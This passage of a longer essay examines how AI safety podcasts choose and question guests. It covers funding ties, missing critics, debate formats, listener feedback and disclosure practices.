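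The special issue also relied on insiders. Its editors, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, told Hendrix that they had gathered papers about power in AI that were proving hard to publish, and that the contributors then reviewed each other's work. Metcalf said earlier reviewers had often objected that such papers were too negative about a community or generalised too much, and he wanted a more supportive process. Contributors who share a complaint are not its most demanding reviewers, even if Metcalf is right that mainstream computing venues discourage this kind of criticism. Critics of AI safety would raise the same objection if AI safety researchers reviewed each other's work this way.

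### A complaint from inside the funding circle

*The perils of AI safety's insularity* comes from much closer to the field. It appeared in Transformer, a publication about AI, and discloses that Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, which also funds 80,000 Hours and AXRP.

According to the article, Coefficient has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on "navigating transformative AI". The article also describes ties that counting guests by employer would miss. METR, for example, began as a project of Christiano's Alignment Research Center and has hired people from leading AI companies, Coefficient and 80,000 Hours. Many researchers live in London or the San Francisco Bay Area, where colleagues are often also friends, housemates or partners. The article describes a risk that people will mistake groupthink for truth and that a few ideas will come to dominate.

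Its main example is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a neural network. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in it "misguided" and attributed it partly to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Some language researchers complain that newcomers to the subject rediscover old methods because they don't take part in the usual academic conferences.

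Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently chosen people for his own team, explained how this can happen without bad intentions. He said it was "just so much easier" to take someone he already knew, because he would have to vet a stranger. A podcast host choosing guests has the same incentive.

Transformer's sources generally thought that people with conflicts of interest were handling them in good faith, and the article did not find that people were behaving badly. The article is also evidence against the crudest version of the complaint, because Transformer depends on Coefficient's money and still described Coefficient's personal and financial ties in public. This shows that at least one grantee felt free to do so, but not that most would.

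The article quotes six researchers by name from its own interviews, and only two of them, Adam Gleave and Marius Hobbhahn, have been on AXRP or the 80,000 Hours Podcast. Both run AI safety organisations, and in the article they mostly explained why the field avoids slow academic publishing. David Krueger and Naomi Saphra, the academics who described why outsiders had distrusted the field, have not been on either podcast, and neither has Hendrycks. Six people are too few to prove a pattern, but the comparison takes a minute and could be repeated with any critical article.

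### Narrow compared with what?

The simplest defence of a narrow guest list is that there was hardly anyone else to invite. Transformer concedes that AI safety "labored almost alone for close to a decade", and that a tight network is unsurprising with so few people. This defence works well for AXRP's first year, but it is weaker now that applications to the training programme MATS have risen about twentyfold in three years.

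Another reply is that a specialist show should interview specialists, which is a fair defence of episodes about how a particular method works. AXRP covers research meant to reduce existential risk, and somebody who thinks there is no such risk has no such work to discuss. Nobody criticises a podcast about malaria research for leaving out people who think malaria is harmless. But the comparison fails when guests say how likely a catastrophe is, because that question is still open, while the harm from malaria is well established. The defence is also weaker for the 80,000 Hours Podcast than for AXRP, because the 80,000 Hours Podcast helps people decide which problem to work on.

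How narrow a guest list looks also depends on what it is compared with. *Whose Safety?* (2026) examines 2,182 AI safety papers and 4,226 AI ethics papers from 2020 to 2025. Three topics account for 72% of the safety papers: interpretability (34.9%), red-teaming, or attacking a model to find its weaknesses (19.3%), and alignment training (18.2%). Only about 1% of the safety papers are studies of people, and 97.1% appeared at venues for machine learning or language processing.

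Compared with the safety literature, AXRP looks fairly broad. Judging by their titles, at least seven of its 58 episodes (12%) are about law, politics or journalism, such as Gabriel Weil on suing AI companies and Shakeel Hashim on reporting about AI. Episodes and papers are different units, so the percentages can't be compared exactly, but a host who picked guests in proportion to the safety literature would probably have had fewer lawyers. AXRP looks very narrow compared with the ethics literature, where many more papers draw on the people and institutions that use AI systems. Both comparisons are fair, so anyone who calls a show narrow should specify the comparison.

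People within the pool also disagree with each other. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer asked them to answer from their own understanding instead of deferring to others. One question was whether the community had made any big mistakes. The experts were more divided than an outsider might have guessed.

Recent episodes of the 80,000 Hours Podcast have a similar range of views. Max Harms, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, said on the show that human extinction is the default result of building something vastly smarter than people. Lalwani and Winter-Levy argued that AI probably won't break nuclear deterrence but could still start an arms race. These disputes show a lot about how the field divided, though almost everyone in them thought the subject urgent.

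### Who is missing

Ahmed is on neither guest list. She appears instead on a critics' show, in the episode *AI Safety’s Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, where she explains at length why she thinks the community keeps reproducing its own sense of urgency. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who wrote another paper in the same special issue, are missing from both lists too. So are Yann LeCun, Melanie Mitchell and Arvind Narayanan, three computer scientists well known for doubting the usual arguments about AI catastrophe. Some of them may have been invited and refused, which an episode list would not show.

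Because the critics are absent, someone who works only from these recordings will hear their objections mainly in paraphrase, from people who have already rejected them. People who paraphrase an objection tend to choose the version that has a ready answer. A historian should read the critic's own statement of a criticism, and check whether the host described the same argument, before writing that the field had considered and answered it.

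Serving leaders of large institutions are missing for a different reason. Wiblin preferred to wait until they had left, so the archive will tend to contain their recollections, not what they were prepared to say while making decisions. People who tried AI safety and gave it up are even harder to find. A show that looks for guests who are currently doing well, as Wiblin said his did, has little reason to invite someone whose project failed or who stopped believing in it. Their reasons for leaving would be some of the best evidence about what the field got wrong, but readers are more likely to find those reasons in resignation letters, forum posts and rejected grant applications.

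A narrow pool of guests most distorts how much agreement there appears to be. If 15 AXRP guests expect powerful AI within 20 years, their agreement is weaker evidence than 15 independent opinions would be, because people take up the subject partly because they expect powerful AI soon, and those who don't expect it mostly work on something else. The interviews can support a claim about what most of Filan's guests expected, but a claim about most AI researchers would need a survey that also included people he had no reason to invite.

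## Ways for hosts to get harder questions asked

Hosts could invite the critics missing from these shows to question the regular guests directly. In the Georgetown conversation that 80,000 Hours released, Wiblin said the podcast had never got round to debates. He imagined either arguing with a guest until they got to the bottom of a disagreement, or mediating between two guests with different views. He admitted to "a degree of cowardice" about this, because he found it socially awkward to disagree with someone in front of a large audience and wasn't sure how hard to push.

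### Two guests who disagree

Some listeners also wanted debates. In a forum thread titled *The 80,000 Hours podcast should host debates*, a listener called Jack wrote that the hosts challenged guests well, but he still wondered what an expert on the other side would say. Harris replied that the team would definitely like to experiment and asked for ideas for a pilot.

Other commenters thought a debate might make a complicated question seem to have only two sides. One argued that listeners are more likely to think they have heard every opinion after hearing two guests than after hearing one. Harris preferred an "anti-debate", in which the guests try to work out together what is true.

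Jack's example was an episode of the Future of Life Institute Podcast in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the psychologist Steven Pinker discussed the dangers of AI. Neither changed the other's mind, but Jack found it useful to hear them answer each other. He would have preferred an opponent who knew more about AI than Pinker did. A host's beliefs matter less when someone in the conversation has good reason to challenge them. Jack also recommended *Unbelievable?*, where a Christian host moderates between Christians and atheists, and said he couldn't tell from the moderating which side the host was on.

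80,000 Hours later made something that resembles a debate. In *AGI disagreements and misconceptions*, Wiblin and Rodriguez (2025) alternated their own discussion with extracts from past guests, including Ajeya Cotra on the stories of AI disaster that she doesn't believe. The format is easy to produce and shows listeners that the guests differ, but the guests can't reply to each other or to the hosts because their parts come from old recordings.

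Spencer Greenberg, who hosts a general-interest podcast, has tried something close to Harris's anti-debate. Clearer Thinking's *Critiquing Effective Altruism* (2022) was the fourth in a series of episodes with guests who seriously disagreed. Greenberg told them that the aim was to find out why they disagreed, not to win over the audience. The guests were Michael Nielsen, a scientist who had written an essay both praising and criticizing effective altruism, and Cotra, who then worked at Open Philanthropy.

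Nielsen asked some of the hardest questions himself. He asked Cotra whether she thought the people doing the most good were effective altruists. She said a disproportionate number were, but not a majority. He asked for an example of someone who wasn't, and she named the Gates Foundation and companies such as Amazon. Nielsen then passed on a complaint from libertarian friends that effective altruists should simply start companies. Cotra answered that the movement had shifted towards helping those markets can't serve, such as animals and people not yet born. When Greenberg asked whether that was really why effective altruists focused on them, she said most wouldn't put it that way.

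Greenberg said at the start that the subject was very important to him. Later he explained to listeners, with some sympathy, how a person could come to feel that buying an ice cream meant letting someone die. Nielsen replied that this principle led a surprising number of people into a terrible quandary, and that they often had to find their own way out with help from friends. Without Nielsen, Greenberg and Cotra might have stopped at the sympathetic explanation.

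The main difficulty is finding two people who know the subject, disagree about it and will listen to each other. Cotra listened well, and at one point restated Nielsen's argument about the movement's small circle of intellectual leaders. There is no evidence that paired guests generally reveal more than they would alone. Cotra has also appeared alone on the 80,000 Hours Podcast, so a reader could compare what she said on the same subjects in both settings.

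### A host who argues

Liron Shapira built a show on the kind of argument that Wiblin found awkward. He started Doom Debates in 2024 to get more people arguing about whether AI will cause human extinction. By early June 2026 it had 167 episodes, including interviews and livestreams as well as debates.

*Humanity's forum for high-quality discourse about AI extinction risk*, Shapira's fundraising page for Doom Debates, gives an unusually detailed account of the show's costs. Production costs $150,000 a year, including $120,000 for a producer, and Shapira takes no income from the show. Viewers have donated more than $250,000. One of them gave $200,000, which is between half and three-quarters of the total according to the page's list of donations. The list doesn't name this donor, so listeners can't check whether a guest has ties to the show's largest supporter.

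From the start, Shapira had trouble getting opponents to appear. In the summer of 2024, he expected to make about two reaction or solo episodes a week and one debate every two weeks. In a reaction episode, he plays someone else's video and responds to it. He told Michaël Trazzi, who was considering a donation, that these episodes were easier to make and let him examine prominent people's claims without having to persuade them to come on. He could also argue better when he didn't have to do it in real time. One reaction episode replaced a planned debate with David Shapiro, a YouTuber who had changed his mind about taking part. But Shapira always gets the last word in this format, so listeners don't find out whether the other person had a good reply.

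Trazzi admired Shapira's stamina, but worried that setting "doomers" against everyone else could make AI safety look like an apocalyptic cult. He also thought Shapira's debate with Guillaume Verdon, an entrepreneur who favours faster AI development, might have done harm. Shapira kept asking Verdon the same question about the inputs and outputs of his start-up's technology. Trazzi considered the question fair, but said that by repeating it, Shapira didn't show the audience he was engaging with Verdon's plan. Shapira called the debate his worst. Wiblin tries to avoid this kind of loop by objecting only once.

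A more promising technique, sometimes called an ideological Turing test, is for the host to state the guest's view well enough that the guest accepts the summary. A 2026 episode of Doom Debates covered whether the AI critic Eliezer Yudkowsky had called for violence in a magazine article. According to its chapter titles, Shapira "passes" the test and, about fifteen minutes later, finds common ground with his opponent. The show chose those titles, so they are weak evidence that the technique worked, but any host could try it for free.

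Shapira thinks the danger is urgent, and he measures his success partly by support for AI safety laws and for PauseAI protests. He therefore has the most reason to press people who dismiss the danger. A safety researcher who shares his fears might face less opposition on Doom Debates than a sceptic would, which leaves much of the insider problem unsolved. Shapira avoids this when he moderates a debate between other people, as he did with Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and the policy writer Dean Ball.

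It is not known whether the debates change anyone's mind. In March 2026, Shapira announced in *Doom Debates* that the economist Noah Smith had returned to explain why his estimate of the risk had risen tenfold, but the announcement doesn't show that an earlier conversation with Shapira caused the rise. A viewer suggested ending each debate by asking both sides what evidence would change their minds, then publishing the answers and checking them later. Shapira said he would try it on some guests. Even if the debates persuaded nobody, the published answers would give historians a dated record of what each person had expected.

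### Giving critics their own show

A podcast that invites only critics directly addresses the narrow choice of guests. *New EA Podcast* announced such a show about effective altruism. The show opened with Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, researchers who had criticised how people study existential risk. Another of its first three episodes featured Vaden Masrani and Ben Chugg, who object to the movement's use of expected value. The host had started work on the show before FTX collapsed, and worried that by its launch it would seem to be attacking a movement already in trouble.

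One listener had known the dispute over Cremer and Kemp's work only second-hand. After hearing the two critics directly in the episode, he commented that he didn't agree with everything they said but couldn't understand why effective altruists had reacted so badly to them. One comment can't show how the whole audience responded, but it illustrates what people lose when they hear a critic only in paraphrase.

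Hosts who invite critics still have to decide how hard to question them, since a critic who faces only agreement can leave a proposal as vague as an insider can. The host was still experimenting, and said that the first two episodes differed considerably in how much he pushed back. One guest had objected to calling people "aligned" with effective altruism, and a commenter wanted the host to press him or her on what a better way of choosing people would be. The host admitted that he had no good solution himself.

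Another commenter recommended interviewing people at the core of the movement about its flaws, because outsiders often lack the context to understand its trade-offs. He suggested five people, including Eli Lifland. Interviewing insiders would produce better-informed criticism, but it would also bring back the friendships and shared assumptions that a critics' show could avoid. A host could instead interview an outside critic first and ask an insider to respond to the recording in the next episode, so that neither would need to agree to a debate.

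### Journalists who join the cause

John Sherman came to AI safety from journalism, where he had won a Peabody Award, a major American broadcasting prize. He started his podcast *For Humanity* in late 2023, after he read about the risk of extinction from AI and became alarmed. Eighteen months later it had more than 150,000 YouTube subscribers, according to *John Sherman Joins CAIS as Director of Public Engagement*, in which the nonprofit Center for AI Safety announced that it had hired him for that role and as its national spokesperson.

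Sherman had no career in AI research to protect when he began, and he can ask the basic questions that specialists skip. But he started the show because he already accepted its central claim. The AI Risk Network's *For Humanity* promises to "name and meet the heroes and villains". That might produce tough interviews with company executives, but there is little reason to expect tough ones with the researchers he considers heroes. He also later took a job with an employer in the field.

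Sherman may have since lost the job. *dirk's quick takes*, a post on a discussion forum, reported that the centre had fired Sherman for saying that members of the public would try to destroy AI laboratories if they understood the danger. The post relied on a tweet by Shapira, and no confirming statement from the centre has turned up. If the account is right, it shows how an advocacy group's concern for its reputation can limit what a host it employs may say.

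Complete outsiders can also be taken by surprise. The podcast company Pushkin interviewed Sam Bankman-Fried in May 2022, three months after Wiblin did. Five days after FTX filed for bankruptcy, Pushkin replayed the interview in *Sam Bankman-Fried Revisited* (2022) and tried to work out what to make of his answers.

An outside host needs time to learn the subject, and independence from the cause if the aim is to test its claims. *Machine Learning Street Talk* seems a better model than *For Humanity* because its hosts can discuss how METR measures AI without a mission to warn the public. A fairer test of what an outsider adds would be to have an insider and an outsider interview the same AI safety researcher from the same preparation notes, but nobody appears to have done this.

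### The same question for everyone

Guests may find a hard question less insulting if the host asks it of every guest. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, Euan McLean asked 17 experts whether the AI safety community had made or was making any big mistakes. They criticised the community freely but disagreed about what had gone wrong.

| Mistake | Experts who named it |
|---|---|
| Relying too much on abstract argument | 9 |
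| Being too insular | 8 |
| Communicating badly with the wider world | 6 |
| Helping to bring OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind into existence | 5 |
| Thinking too little for themselves | 4 |
| Being too close to the leading AI companies | 3 |
| Calling for a pause in AI development | 3 |
| Neglecting public opinion and government policy | 3 |

Some people appear in more than one row. The numbers are minimums, because McLean didn't ask each expert about every possible mistake. Nine people complained about abstract argument, for instance, but the other eight may have agreed without thinking to mention it.

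Daniel Filan, one of the experts, compared the community's part in founding the leading AI companies to people worried about climate change founding the three biggest oil companies, though he wasn't sure how far the charge was true. A host who believes it has a hard question to ask every guest from those companies. Adam Gleave said the community had quite possibly been harmful for the world. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, thought it spent too much effort on gaining money and influence, and that this made outsiders distrust it.

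The answers also reveal disagreements that a general discussion might have hidden. Several people criticised the theoretical research of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the field's oldest organisations. Evan Hubinger defended it, arguing that there had been no highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on at the time, but he agreed that the best work was now experimental. Three experts opposed campaigning for a pause, while one supported it.

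McLean's sample limits what we can conclude from his numbers. He looked for senior people with varied opinions and backgrounds, but also for people he could easily reach. Everyone he interviewed accepted, at least to some degree, that AI could threaten human existence. Nobody from MIRI was available, so the organisation couldn't answer much of the criticism. McLean also changed the wording of his questions as he went along, and the experts sometimes understood them differently.

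There were ties here too. FAR.AI, which Gleave founded, published the results, and Gleave and many of the other participants commented on early drafts. Their criticism stayed in the published version, which suggests that letting people see a text beforehand doesn't necessarily make it bland, though McLean doesn't say what they asked him to change.

A podcast could adopt the question, which would take a few minutes per episode. The question would work better with a second part about the guest's own mistakes, since blaming "the community" can be a comfortable way to blame other people. The host should keep the wording fixed so that readers can compare answers from year to year. But guests who know the show would have time to prepare a harmless confession, and no trial has shown whether a standard question gets more out of them than a good improvised one.

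### What listeners notice

Listeners can spot a question that both host and guest missed. 80,000 Hours invites regular listeners to join an advisory group and sends members a short feedback form a few days after each episode. The team says the replies help it decide whom to interview, what to discuss and how to approach the conversation. Filan has a feedback form for AXRP, and the host of the critics' podcast offered an anonymous one for feedback people didn't want to post publicly.

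Listener feedback may not address what a historian cares about. In the conversation with the Georgetown students, Harris estimated that 30% of the show's negative feedback was that Wiblin spoke too fast. Feedback also helped persuade the team to do more on mental health, after an episode on the subject became the show's most popular. These are sensible uses of feedback, but they do more to improve the show for listeners than to test a guest's claims.

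People who volunteer to fill in forms about a podcast probably like it and accept many of its premises. Even so, a form might have drawn out davidc's unspoken objection to Bankman-Fried's argument about risk. It would help to ask "What should the host have asked?" as well as asking for a rating. 80,000 Hours has not published how often replies led to harder questions, so there is no way to judge the group's effect.

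Feedback after release also comes too late for that guest. Asking listeners for questions beforehand avoids the problem, and some of Wiblin's sharper questions to Jan Leike came from listeners. A host can read out a stranger's question without personally making the accusation in it. The host still has to follow up, because the listener isn't there to do it.

Hosts could also open a public discussion under each episode. A commenter in the thread about debates suggested making the EA Forum the official place for this. Guests could then answer in writing, and readers could see who raised each objection. However, moderating the replies would take staff time, and most replies would still come from people already interested in effective altruism.

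### Stating ties and fixing old episodes

Disclosure helps readers see where to be careful, though it won't make a host ask harder questions. A host could spend twenty seconds at the start naming their employer, the show's funder and any close connection with the guest. The same details should appear above the transcript.

Shows need a similar note about edit rights. It could state whether the guest saw the questions, read the transcript or asked for cuts, and how many minutes the guest removed, without revealing what those minutes contained. Some guests might dislike even this, since listeners would wonder what was in a twelve-minute cut. A show could avoid singling anyone out by printing the note on every episode, including those with no cuts.

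Corrections belong next to the statement they correct. In the Bankman-Fried episode's entry in podcast apps, 80,000 Hours (2022) links to both the original blog post and Wiblin's clarifications, so readers can still see what the show first published. Wiblin also released a separate episode with his reaction, and its notes point listeners to an older interview about why breaking rules for a good cause is a bad idea. Keeping the original available is far better than quietly replacing it, but someone who lands in the middle of the transcript still needs a marker beside the argument about risk. Caspar Oesterheld's wrong answer, which Filan corrected in the episode notes, needs a marker too.

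None of these shows has tested whether listeners remember a disclosure or trust an interview less after hearing one. The case for disclosure is that it takes almost no effort and gives listeners information they would otherwise have to search for in staff pages and grant lists.

### Would the guests still come?

The main objection to all the tougher formats is that guests will refuse to appear or will say less. A commenter on the critics' podcast guessed that people share things "in inverse proportion to how much you call them out". Shapiro's withdrawal from his debate with Shapira fits the worry about refusals. Wiblin expected a politician as powerful as Joe Biden to turn down any interview that looked too difficult.

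Shapira has persuaded many people to argue with him on Doom Debates. In December 2024, the show released a debate of an hour and three-quarters with Roon, a pseudonymous member of OpenAI's technical staff. Its guests also include the Nobel Prize winner Michael Levitt. These examples show that some people will accept a hard format, but not how many refused, or whether those who came were more guarded than they would have been with Wiblin. Shapira could help answer the first question by publishing a count of invitations and refusals, without naming anybody.

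Edit rights, which Wiblin hopes will make guests more candid, suit some guests better than others. A researcher explaining a paper may be nervous or misremember a figure, and usually has little to hide beyond what the paper and its data would reveal. Letting that person re-record a muddled answer makes the interview more accurate, and readers can check the new answer against the published work. Letting guests cut passages does more harm when they run a company, a grant programme or a government office. The public often has no other way to learn how such people respond to awkward questions, and even an evasive answer is worth recording.

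If a leader won't be interviewed without a veto over the answers, the host can publish the questions and say the invitation is still open. Shapira does something similar when he analyses the claims of people who decline to appear.

Many guests in AI safety are both researchers and representatives of powerful organisations, as Leike was in 2023. A host could let such a guest revise some parts of the conversation but not others. For example, a host could have let Leike revise his explanation of how to train an AI critic, but not his answers about who controlled the computing power that OpenAI had promised. The host would have to settle this before recording and tell listeners which parts the guest could revise.
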